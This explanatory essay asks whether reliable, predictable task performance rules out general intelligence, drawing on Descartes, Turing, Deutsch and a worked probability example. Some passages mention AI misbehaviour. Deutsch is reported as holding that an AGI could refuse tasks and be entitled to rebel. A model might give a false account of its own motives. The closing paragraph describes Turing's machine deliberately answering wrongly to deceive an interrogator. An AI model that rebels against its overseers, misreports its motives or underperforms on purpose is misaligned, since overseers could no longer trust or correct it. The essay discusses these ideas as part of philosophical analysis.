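# Does reliable, predictable task performance rule out general intelligence?

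## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more accurately than any person, and hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it as a stock example of a machine that is very good at something and yet has no general intelligence, meaning, roughly, an ability to cope with many kinds of problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sets calculators beside chess programs and beside bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that some current AI systems do have general intelligence. Even they hold that the calculator lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations", in a line quoted by the philosophy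 news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Both sides agree that a calculator is not generally intelligent, but the reason is less clear, because two facts about it could explain this. It gives the right product practically every time, without surprises, and it can do almost nothing except arithmetic. Some people think the reason is its predictable success, and they apply the same argument to other machines.

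A calculator's inability to do anything but arithmetic seems to be why people judge it unintelligent, and its reliability seems to be incidental. Suppose a fault makes it get one multiplication in ten wrong, in no particular pattern. It is now less reliable and less predictable, but nobody would think it any closer to intelligence. If it instead multiplied exactly as well as before but could also plan a journey and learn a card game from the printed rules, most people would want to reconsider their judgement.

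Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, collects papers from a 1991 meeting. In it, the philosopher Larry Hauser defends the unpopular view that his calculator thinks, because calculating is thinking and his calculator calculates. He works through four reasons for denying this: the calculator has no consciousness, it has no will of its own, its symbols mean nothing to it, and calculation is the only thing resembling thought that it can do. None of these is reliability, though the complaint about will, that computers "can only do what we tell them", is the closest to it. The computer scientist William Rapaport notes in reply that this complaint could mean that computers' behaviour is entirely predictable, and he answers it with an example. On many calculators, a user can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing the multiplication key and then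 pressing the equals key repeatedly, and often no manual mentions this.

Hauser considers the objection about the calculator's missing abilities one of the two most serious, though he ultimately rejects it. To resolve this, Rapaport separates a minimal sense of "thinking", which requires only one mental ability, from a maximal sense, which requires all or most of them. He says the calculator thinks only in the minimal sense. General intelligence is closer to the maximal sense, so a reader can accept everything Hauser argues for and still hold that the calculator lacks general intelligence.

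### The inference and the objection to it

Written out, the reasoning from reliability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system does task T reliably and predictably.
2. A generally intelligent system would not do T reliably and predictably.
3. Therefore the system is not generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. For the calculator, premise 1 and the conclusion are both true, which makes the argument look better than it is. But the calculator's narrowness already explains why the conclusion is true, so its truth lends little support to premise 2. Few people would state premise 2 so baldly, but something like it may lie behind the complaint that computers only do what people tell them, which Hauser counts among the most common arguments against AI.

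The objection is that very different arrangements can produce the same record of success. Let T be the multiplication of two six-digit numbers, and imagine a client who sends off pairs of numbers and gets back correct products. The client sees nothing else. Any of these could be at work:

- Case A: a narrow system does the task. A pocket calculator computes the product.
- Case B: a general system does the task through a specialised part. An accountant types the numbers into a calculator and copies out the display.
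- Case C: a general system does the task with its general ability. A person multiplies on paper, having learned the method at school, and checks the result.

The accountant and the person with the paper are both generally intelligent in any ordinary sense, and both satisfy premise 1. If that description is fair, premise 2 is false for this task. A defender of premise 2 could reply that the person with the paper would never really match the calculator's accuracy, or that a person who did would be following a drilled routine and making little use of general intelligence at the time. Both replies have some support, since people make mistakes in long multiplication and can learn to do it with little attention.

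The cases also need to be distinguished carefully. Rapaport imagines adding two numbers in his head while also adding them on a calculator, so that one person reaches the same answer by two separate processes. He also imagines someone who never learned to add but can follow instructions for using a calculator. In Rapaport's view, this person adds by pressing the buttons, yet could truthfully claim not to know how to add. Even the method can be the same in a narrow system and a general one. Hauser points out that a calculator, a laptop programmed to imitate it and a human being might all follow the same addition procedure. If they do, he thinks, they add in exactly the same sense, whatever else each can or cannot do.

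### The terms

From here on, *reliability* means the rate at which a system succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions. The task and the conditions both matter. For example, a calculator with an eight-digit display is extremely reliable at products that fit on the display, but it cannot show every digit of a longer product.

Engineers often use the word more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to assess AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or making purchases. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures consistency separately from success. An evaluator runs each task several times, takes the fraction *p* of runs that succeed, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over the tasks. A system scores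 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds on half its runs of every task. The inference above concerns consistency and success together. The paper also treats all four dimensions as independent of raw capability, so a weak system can be very reliable within its limits and a highly capable one can be unreliable.

*Predictability* is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do. It depends on the observer as well as on the system, which is why the trick with the equals key surprises some owners of calculators and not the engineers. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word for something else, namely whether a system's own stated confidence matches its rate of success.)

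Predicting the result also differs from predicting the steps. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could foresee that it would steer towards winning positions but could not foresee its exact moves. Arbital's online reference article *Vingean uncertainty* explains that anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

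The article adds a thought experiment to show that how well someone can predict the steps does not determine how well they can predict the result. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

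Most calculator users are in a similar position to Deep Blue's programmers. They are confident that the product will be right, but they couldn't name its digits beforehand and know nothing about the operations inside the circuit. "Predictable" in premise 1 can thus mean at least two things: that we know the output will be right, or that we know what the output will be. An argument that switches between these meanings is invalid. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play. Multiplication is close to this because each problem has one right answer, so any person or machine that multiplies competently will give the same output.

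A *narrow system* is one that can do a single task or a small fixed set of tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, use nearly the same definition in their classification of systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They place calculator software at the lowest level, Level 0, under "Narrow Non-AI", along with compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run. They classify systems by performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and by generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. Very high performance on one task does not determine a system's generality.

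In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) gives a practical sign that a system is narrow: after a small change in a task's context or specification, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well again. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate narrowness with a self-driving car that cannot offer a legal move when a chessboard is put in front of its camera, and with the best chess program, which cannot find its way to city hall.

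*General intelligence* will mean, as a working definition, the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. This stays close to the definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt, and the clause about unfamiliar situations matches Goertzel's requirement that such a system handle problems its creators did not anticipate. Nobody has an agreed definition, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing, "artificial or natural", as she told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

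The working definition allows for degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who criticise the plain division into narrow and general and replace it with five levels of generality. The definition also leaves open whether a general system succeeds steadily or erratically, so it does not decide premise 2 in advance.

A *specialised part* is a component that does one kind of task within a larger system. The *whole system* is everything that an assessor counts as part of the thing being assessed, including any tools. Both terms depend on where the assessor draws the line. An accountant's calculator is a narrow system when assessed alone, but the same calculator is a specialised part of a general system when assessed together with the accountant.

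The same choice comes up with AI. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can call on Wolfram Alpha, a separate program for computation. Goertzel counts this combination as one system with a subsystem, provided that the language model does most of the coordinating and most of the interacting with the user. Another assessor could reasonably test the language model without its tools and report a different result for arithmetic. Both reports could be correct, provided that each assessor says what they tested.

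### Three claims about reliability

People who use the calculator as an example in this debate often conflate three claims of very different strength. Let R stand for reliable, predictable success at some task, G for general intelligence, and P(G | R) for the probability that a system has G given that it shows R.

| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Reliability proves a lack of general intelligence | P(G \| R) = 0 |
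| Reliability is some evidence of a lack | P(G \| R) < P(G) |
| Reliability fails to prove that general intelligence is present | P(G \| R) < 1 |

Each claim in the table implies the ones below it, provided G had some chance of being true to begin with, but no claim implies the ones above it. The calculator succeeds reliably without general intelligence, which establishes only the bottom row. Inferring a higher row from this example is an easy mistake to make.

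It is widely accepted that reliability does not prove general intelligence, even among people who disagree about most other questions in the field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that excellent performance on one type of task, even an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise requires breadth as well as specialised performance. Chen and colleagues, who think that machines have already achieved general intelligence, still do not count a calculator as generally intelligent.

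The claim that reliability proves a lack of general intelligence is disputed, and the accountant and the person with the paper are direct counterexamples. Some accounts of general intelligence even require reliability. Morris and colleagues report that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines general intelligence as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. They also object to calling a language model an AGI if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. On these views, premise 2 is backwards, because erratic performance is what casts doubt on general intelligence.

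Whether reliability is *some* evidence that a system lacks general intelligence is harder to settle, because it depends on which systems the observer is comparing. The claim holds exactly when general systems are less likely than other systems to show R, or P(R | G) < P(R | not G). If the observer finds a page of flawless multiplications in an office, the claim is probably true, since calculators and spreadsheets rarely make mistakes and clerks working by hand sometimes do. In an examination hall without calculators, the claim is false, because everyone there has general intelligence and a perfect paper is no reason to doubt it.

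Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 AI models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which is a reason to measure the two separately. But their results bear only indirectly on whether reliable performance rules out general intelligence, because they compared AI agents with one another. Testing that claim requires comparing general systems with narrow ones on the same task.

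## Why would reliable performance suggest a lack of intelligence?

Near the end of part five of his *Discourse on Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes notes that some animals outdo people at certain things. He treats this as a sign that animals have no minds. He compares them to a clock, which is made only of wheels and weights yet measures time more exactly than people can with all their skill.

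The mathematician Alan Turing and the physicist David Deutsch have also written things that sound like premise 2, the claim that a generally intelligent system would not do a task reliably and predictably. But all three made more careful arguments, which depend on something other than reliability.

### Descartes on clocks and animals

Descartes, who held that animals are machines without consciousness, was answering a popular case for animal intelligence. The essayist Michel de Montaigne had argued that similar results come from similar faculties, so a swallow that picks the best nesting place out of a thousand must be using judgement much as a person would. In a later edition of his essay, Montaigne also inferred richer faculties from richer results. Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, explains Descartes's reply that the same kind of result can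 have two kinds of cause. For example, the last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a hand tipped the first one.

Some of Descartes's remarks seem to infer a lack of intelligence from reliability itself. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, he writes that the superior performance of animals "can even be used to prove they act naturally and mechanically". He thinks that swallows arriving in spring operate like clocks. In his early notebooks, he suspects that animals lack free will because some of their actions are so perfect.

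The *Discourse* has the full argument. Descartes imagines machines that look and act like people, and offers two tests for exposing them. Such a machine might utter words, and might even cry out when someone touched it in a certain spot, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. It might also do some things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others. He then applies the same thinking about breadth to animals:

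1. An animal does some task T as well as people do, or better.
2. It shows no such skill at many other tasks.
3. Reason is a "universal instrument", which its owner can use in all kinds of situations.
4. So if the animal did T by reason, it would show skill at those other tasks too.
5. It does not, so it does not do T by reason.

Descartes supports step 3 by contrasting reason with bodily organs. An organ needs a particular arrangement for each action, so a machine would need a separate arrangement for every occasion in life. He considers it practically impossible for one machine to have enough of them.

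The argument fails without step 2. If an animal kept time as well as a clock and also did well at everything else asked of it, Descartes would have no grounds for denying it reason. Step 1 could be much weaker, because the same objection would apply to an animal that did T only passably and failed at everything else.

Outstanding performance does have a supporting role. Descartes reasons that if animals owed their best feats to a mind, they would have more ingenuity than any of us and would surpass us at everything. The better an animal does at T, the more skill we should expect from it elsewhere, and the more its failures count against it. In terms of probability, let S be success at T and F be failure at many other tasks. The evidence then splits into two factors:

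P(S and F | reason) / P(S and F | mechanism) = [P(S | reason) / P(S | mechanism)] × [P(F | S, reason) / P(F | S, mechanism)]

Descartes argues that the second factor is tiny, because a reasoning creature that succeeded at T would be unlikely to fail at so many other tasks. Reliability is evidence against intelligence only if the first factor is below 1. It probably is for timekeeping, since clocks keep time better than people do, but Descartes gives no reason to think that this holds for tasks in general. In a letter of 1638, he presents both kinds of evidence together, writing that the movements of animals are "often more regular and certain than those of the wisest men", but that in many other things animals fail worse than the greatest fools.

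Newman illustrates the method with a modern example, the wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion she did this forty times. Her routine was just as regular before anyone moved the cricket, but it looked like foresight until the conditions changed and she carried on as before.

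Step 4 is open to objection because people's talents are uneven too. A brilliant chess player can be a hopeless cook, and nobody concludes that she plays chess without reasoning. Descartes therefore needs the failures to be wide-ranging and severe, with no other explanation. He considers one alternative explanation, that animals lack the right body parts for speech, and replies that parrots can pronounce words, while people born deaf and mute invent signs.

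Descartes has more trouble with people who do not show the behaviour he demands. Infants do not talk, and some competent adults speak only when spoken to. Newman considers this a good objection and thinks Descartes answers it only partially, by crediting infants with minds because they have the same nature as adults. Descartes may be judging each species by its best specimens. That answer would be hard to apply to a machine that is the only one of its kind.

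Scholars disagree about how much the two tests could show even if they worked. According to Newman, the standard interpretation, which he finds in Noam Chomsky, John Cottingham and others, is that a creature that fails the tests lacks reason and one that passes them has it. Newman argues that Descartes meant only that failing a test shows that behaviour is mechanical. On this reading, passing doesn't establish that a creature has reason, because a sufficiently complex machine could also pass. As evidence, Newman cites an earlier work in which Descartes supposes that a machine built by God could make more kinds of movement than Descartes himself could imagine.

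The main evidence against Newman is Descartes's letter to Newcastle, which also appears to contain a positive test for a thinking soul. Descartes writes that one kind of outward action can assure us that a body contains such a soul, which is the use of words or signs that suit a topic and do not express a passion. A magpie that says good-day to its mistress because it hopes for a treat does not count. Newman replies that Descartes discusses such a test nowhere else, and that this passage is too brief to settle whether he meant to exclude every possible machine. Newman's reply is a reason for caution, but the passage still fits the standard interpretation better than his.

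Newman also raises, in a footnote, a question that matters more for the inference from reliability. Suppose an animal fails a test. Does this show that the particular behaviour did not come from reason, or that the animal has no reason at all? He finds some support in the text for the stronger conclusion but prefers the weaker one. If he is right, the argument in the *Discourse* stops short of a verdict on the whole creature, and Descartes needs a further step to get there. (Newman thinks the further step is a principle of economy: if mechanism explains everything an animal does, there is no call to add a soul.)

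Descartes could hardly reject the weaker conclusion, because he thinks rational people do a great deal mechanically. He says that people throw out their hands when they fall without deciding to, and he counts some walking, singing and even talking as equally automatic. Newman adds the example of a driver who works the clutch and gear lever without paying attention to them. These are among the most dependable things people do. So on Descartes's account, a creature with reason can do some tasks mechanically and reliably.

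### Turing on infallible machines

Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, was defending computers when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," though the remark could pass for a criticism of them when read alone. He was speaking to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he had designed, and he turned to machine intelligence only at the end. A timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

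Turing begins with the phrase "acting like a machine", which people use to mean a lack of adaptability. He thinks the phrase comes from people's experience of machines with very little storage. He then gives his opponents a stronger, mathematical argument. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into the provable and the unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. On this argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

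Turing does not name the theorems in the lecture, but he does in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote the following year. They are Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931 and related results that Alonzo Church and Turing published in the 1930s. Together, he says, they mean that if users won't accept an occasional wrong result from a machine, it will give no answer in some cases.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show why with a system that checks whether programs finish running. In a simplified form, the checker reads any program, always finishes its own work, and reports either "this program finishes" or "don't know". Someone writes a program, G, that runs the checker on G's own code. G loops forever if the checker reports that G finishes, and stops otherwise. A report that G finishes would therefore be false, so a checker that is never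 wrong has to answer "don't know", and G then stops. A person who assumes the checker is never wrong can follow these steps to prove that G finishes, which the checker can never report.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a system can have at most two of three properties. It is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. It is a *human-level reasoner* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too. These definitions are strict, so a single case like G is enough to show that a system is not a human-level reasoner. The result leaves open whether a system could have looser versions of all three properties, which Panigrahy and Sharan say could still be useful in many practical applications.

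Turing answers his imagined opponent by asking for "fair play" for the machine. He says engineers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of falling silent. Mathematicians also make blunders when they try new techniques, and we tend to forgive them and let them try again, but we would probably show the machine no mercy. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) interprets the passage as a reply to critics who infer an unbridgeable gap between machines and people from something machines cannot do.

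In his 1948 report, Turing adds an example about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, Gauss is supposed to have written down 483 at once, because he saw that the numbers rise by equal steps and used a shortcut. Turing then imagines a later exercise, 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, in which the ninth number is 112 instead of the expected 111. Gauss might not notice and would answer 1,887, when the correct sum is 1,888. Less intelligent children, adding the numbers one at a time, would be unlikely to make this mistake. So an intelligent method can cause an error, but the same method gives the right answer on all the regular exercises before it.

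*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects that allowing a machine to make mistakes gains it very little. A computer that errs at random may work faster, but the limits that Gödel and Turing discovered still apply to it. This does not undermine Turing's argument, because he did not claim that fallible machines can decide every formula. He needed only to claim that a machine can make mistakes and still be intelligent, as a mathematician can.

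None of this supports premise 2, because infallibility in Turing's sense is different from reliability at a task. Gödel's and Turing's theorems concern machines that never make an error on an unlimited range of questions, including questions designed to defeat the machine answering them. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is a closed task with 810 billion possible questions. A machine with enough storage could hold all the answers in a table and never be wrong, and the theorems don't rule out the same machine doing any number of other things.

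A more recent theorem comes closer to premise 2. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people can usually solve a problem however it is worded. In one example, a patient needs a fixed dose of a drug from two treatments, one delivering a tenth of the dose per second and the other delivering half. The quickest plan is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. Changing the two rates gives a collection of problems, and each can be worded in many ways, since a rate can be written as a fraction, in words, or as a computer program that calculates it.

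Bastounis and colleagues prove that, whichever single wording is chosen for each problem, some specialised AI gets every problem right. But an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will give wrong answers infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. They think an AGI would have to cope with every wording, so they conclude that an AGI that always answers must be fallible.

The theorem still allows very high reliability. A system that makes one mistake in every trillion questions would be far more dependable than any person, even though it would be wrong infinitely often if the questions never stopped. Anyone with access to an AI's program can write questions that defeat it, and Bastounis and colleagues show that these need be no longer than roughly the length of the program plus 3,300 characters. Such questions don't come up in ordinary tasks like checking an invoice.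 The AI can also avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues describe a system that handles every wording of a question, works for a set number of minutes, and then either gives a correct answer with an explanation or gives up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which recommends training language models to decline to answer more often, cites the theorem as a warning but does not claim that current models have the consistency the theorem assumes.

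On predictability, the 1947 lecture points away from premise 2. Turing takes up the complaint that computers can only do what people instruct them to do, and he imagines a machine that can alter its own instructions. After some time it might still be producing the results its builders wanted, but by a much more efficient method that none of them had foreseen. He compares it to a pupil who has learned much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he says that we would be obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence. In this example the results are just what everyone expected and only the steps are new. (He answered the related complaint that machines never surprise anyone in 1950.)

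Success alone did not impress him either. He told his audience that it would probably be easy to program the new computer to beat an average chess player, but that he would not consider such a victory very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

### Deutsch on machines that cannot refuse

David Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the most direct modern case for linking dependable performance with a lack of intelligence, also uses chess as its main example. Deutsch points out that any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, far too large for a computer to search completely. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design has come from confining the program's attention ever more narrowly to the branches likely to lead to its fixed goal. He says the ability to consider anything else "has been designed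 out of its constitution", and that this disability is what enables the program to play chess.

An AGI, as Deutsch conceives it, could learn to win at chess but could also choose to abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, invent a new game or refuse to play. He writes that such a program would have "no specifiable functionality", meaning that nobody could set a fixed, testable criterion for a successful output for a given input.

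This is a better argument than appealing to reliability alone because it explains why reliability and narrowness might go together. If engineers make a program dependable by removing everything that could interfere with the task, then it is dependable because it is narrow. There is also some evidence that this narrowing can hurt performance. Panigrahy and Sharan mention that many advanced chess engines still struggle with certain positions that human experts find fairly easy, and they think the engines' narrow approach is probably why.

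But Deutsch has described only one way of becoming reliable. A person can also become reliable by practising, caring about the result or checking the work. A system with no specifiable function overall can still take on a task that has a clear one and do it well every time. For example, any teacher can mark a person's long multiplication, even though nobody can write down a criterion of success for a human life.

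Morris and colleagues' levels of performance and generality require the kind of testable criteria that Deutsch says an AGI cannot have. The two positions conflict if a test is meant to define general intelligence, because Deutsch thinks no list of predetermined functions, however long, amounts to generality. They conflict much less if the test is only meant to measure what a system can do when it cooperates.

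The most important phrase in the essay describes a machine that "cannot help playing chess". Even if a system has played every time someone set up the board, that record doesn't show that it was unable to refuse, which depends on what it could do, including on occasions that never arise. A professional who has turned up for every match in thirty years has the same record as a chess program, but she could still walk out of the next one. Deutsch allows for this when he writes that an AGI might refuse to display its ability and then comply under threat of punishment. Once it complies, its games may look no different from those of a machine that had no choice.

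Deutsch's account of early human societies adds to the difficulty. He writes that there was almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years because cultures trained their children to be psychologically unable to deviate from tradition. By the time people grew up, they had "in effect been reduced to AIs", programmed with the skills needed to enact their culture and pass it on. An observer could have predicted with great confidence how they would make tools and fires. Yet Deutsch considers their brains fully adequate for thinking, and believes their children must have been full of creative ideas.

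Deutsch's own theory of imitation makes it hard for him to argue that the adults had lost their general intelligence in every way that mattered, and that their conformity showed its absence. He holds that nobody can copy a new and complex behaviour, such as making clothes, without understanding what each part of it is for, and that people reach this understanding by guessing at explanations and correcting the guesses. Each generation therefore had to think creatively to reproduce what its parents did. On this view, thousands of years of steady, predictable toolmaking came from people using their general intelligence to copy.

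Deutsch writes that an AGI's choices, "like an AI's", will be hard to predict without running the program, so he doesn't use predictability to distinguish the two. He thinks they differ because nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state which ideas it will never have, whereas the designers of a chess program exclude most ideas from the start. An observer can't tell from a steady record of winning games whether such a proof exists.

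Deutsch draws a moral conclusion from the same distinction. In his view, a present-day AI is not a disabled person, so narrowing it further does it no harm, and giving the voice assistant Siri humiliating tasks may be odd but is not immoral. But he thinks deliberately creating an AGI that could only play chess would be as wrong as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life, and the AGI would be entitled to rebel. If he is right, inferring a lack of intelligence from reliability could do real damage, because someone who saw obedient, faultless work and concluded that nobody was there to be harmed would reach the same conclusion about a thoroughly broken slave as about a chess program.

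Deutsch came closest to premise 2 in an interview that the Dutch research organisation TNO published as *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He said that AI and AGI are "almost the opposite of one another". He argued that an AI has to be obedient, and that AIs do their programmed tasks better than humans can because humans are fundamentally disobedient. His example was guide dogs, which he thought assess traffic and people better than a human would. He said a human is much less dedicated to such a task and will make a mistake sooner or later.

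This gives a reason to expect general intelligence to lower reliability, at least on long and dull tasks, because a mind that can think about anything will sometimes stop thinking about the task. If so, flawless attention over many hours is some evidence that a system is narrow. But this evidence concerns dedication to a task, and it is much weaker for short tasks or for a general system that does not get bored. Deutsch also said that new AI applications need supervision because they make errors at first, so unreliability is not a sign of generality.

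In the same interview, Deutsch argued that nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, because anyone who could would already have the answer. That is plausible for a new scientific theory, where nobody knows in advance what the answer will look like, but it does not hold for multiplication, where someone can specify exactly what would make an answer correct without knowing the answer.

In a later exchange, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a hypothetical future model, which he called GPT-8, that had solved quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity) and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said that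 people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations, in contrast to mechanically turning prompts into output.

Deutsch's test does not depend on reliability. The case for GPT-8's intelligence would be the same whether its record at arithmetic was perfect or poor. The test does require the model's story of why it chose a problem to be true. A model could convincingly explain why quantum gravity attracted it when a user had simply typed in the request, so anyone applying the test would also need to find out how the work began.

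## Does the conclusion follow?

Reliable, predictable performance cannot prove that a system lacks general intelligence, because people who have general intelligence can also perform this way. An airline pilot can land safely thousands of times in a row, and a good pharmacist fills prescriptions for decades with hardly an error.

### People who are reliable on purpose

These people are reliable largely because of their general abilities, so it is hard to dismiss them as exceptions to premise 2. The pilot reads out a checklist she could recite from memory, because she knows that tired people skip steps. The pharmacist asks a colleague to check a dangerous dose. The accountant adds the same figures in two ways and looks for the mistake if the totals differ. To take such precautions, people have to notice their own weaknesses, imagine what could go wrong and find a way to prevent it.

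The defender could reply that the checklist is reliable and the pilot is not. That is partly right, since pilots would forget more without checklists. But somebody had to see the need for the checklist and write it, and the pilot has to recognise an emergency that it doesn't cover.

People who reason from reliability may start from the roughly true claim that narrow devices are reliable, rather than from premise 2, and conclude that a reliable system must be a narrow device. That doesn't follow, because a system that isn't narrow could also be reliable. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, criticises a similar mistake in the argument that people cannot be machines because a man who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, and no such rules exist. Even if living by such rules would make someone a machine, something could be a machine without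 having rules of that kind.

Turing also suggests why people trust such conclusions. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all built for one very limited purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines in general must be like that. Turing compares this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The same explanation fits premise 2. For most of history, every machine that did a task dependably was also narrow, so nobody could tell from experience whether dependable machines had to be narrow.

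### What a perfect record is worth as evidence

A fact can make a conclusion more likely without proving it. How much more likely depends on the alternatives, as a worked example with invented numbers shows.

A sealed box takes in pairs of six-digit numbers and returns their products. It gets 1,000 out of 1,000 right. Inside is a pocket calculator (case A), a person using a calculator (case B) or a person with pencil and paper (case C). Before the test, an observer gives case A a probability of 0.6 and cases B and C 0.2 each, so the probability that the box contains a general system is 0.4. The observer also assumes that the calculator, with or without a person pressing its keys, gets each product right with probability 0.99999, that the person with the pencil does so with probability 0.99, and that mistakes on different products are independent. The chance of a perfect run is then:

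- for A and for B, 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99
- for C, 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

To update, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a perfect run in that case. This gives about 0.594 for A, 0.198 for B and 0.000009 for C. Dividing each by their total, 0.792, gives new probabilities of about 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.00001 for C.

The perfect run nearly rules out case C, the person with the pencil. Cases A and B were equally likely to produce that run, so A is still three times as likely as B. The probability of a general system falls from 0.4 to 0.25 only because case C has been nearly ruled out.

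So the record is strong evidence about how the box did the multiplication, but weak evidence about what else it can do. The run lowers the odds of C relative to either of the other cases by a factor of about 23,000. It lowers the odds of general intelligence by a factor of only 2, from 2:3 to 1:3.

A longer run of correct answers would not help much. The probability of a general system is 0.39 after 10 answers, 0.31 after 100, and 0.25 after 1,000. It then stays at 0.25 even if the box gets a million products right, because no amount of correct multiplication can distinguish a calculator from a person using one. The observer needs a different test, such as asking the box about something other than multiplication.

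The result depends heavily on how accurate the observer thinks case C would be. The next table changes only that estimate.

| Accuracy of C per product | Chance that C gets 1,000 right | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards | General system (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
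| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the person with the pencil is as accurate as the calculator, so the perfect run doesn't help us tell them apart. A person could get closer to this accuracy by doing every product twice and comparing the answers. Turing gives a reason to think that a general system would never be perfect at something it had learned. If a learned process were completely certain in its results, it could not be unlearned. Even if he is right, his argument allows an accuracy of 0.99999, which is high enough that a perfect run is no longer evidence.

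The result depends just as much on which kinds of general system the observer expects. Suppose the starting probability of a general system is again 0.4, but nearly all of it belongs to people using calculators, with 0.39 for B and 0.01 for C. After the perfect run, the probability of a general system is still about 0.39. If the observer reverses those two numbers, it drops to about 0.02. This may explain much of why people find the inference from reliability appealing. Someone who imagines that a general system always works things out in its head has given case B almost no probability. For that person, a perfect run is strong evidence of a narrow device, and any mistake is in the starting assumption, which overlooks the fact that intelligent people use tools.

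Small differences in accuracy between A and B also add up over 1,000 products. If the person with the calculator sometimes mistypes a number, so that accuracy in case B falls to 0.999, then after a perfect run A is about eight times as likely as B, and the probability of a general system falls to 0.11. A perfect run can also raise that probability. If the calculator gets each product right with probability only 0.999 in both A and B, while the person with the pencil checks everything and reaches 0.99999, the probability of a general system rises from 0.4 to 0.55.

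With the original numbers, ten wrong answers in 1,000 would make the observer almost certain that the box contained a person with a pencil, but only because the list of possibilities includes no bad calculators. If it included one that got one product in every hundred wrong, ten mistakes would fit that calculator and the person equally well, and the observer could not treat the errors as a sign of intelligence.

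The calculation also assumes that whatever is in the box is trying to get the products right. Turing discusses this for his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some critics thought the interrogator could set arithmetic problems and recognize the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, though Turing does not comment on the error.

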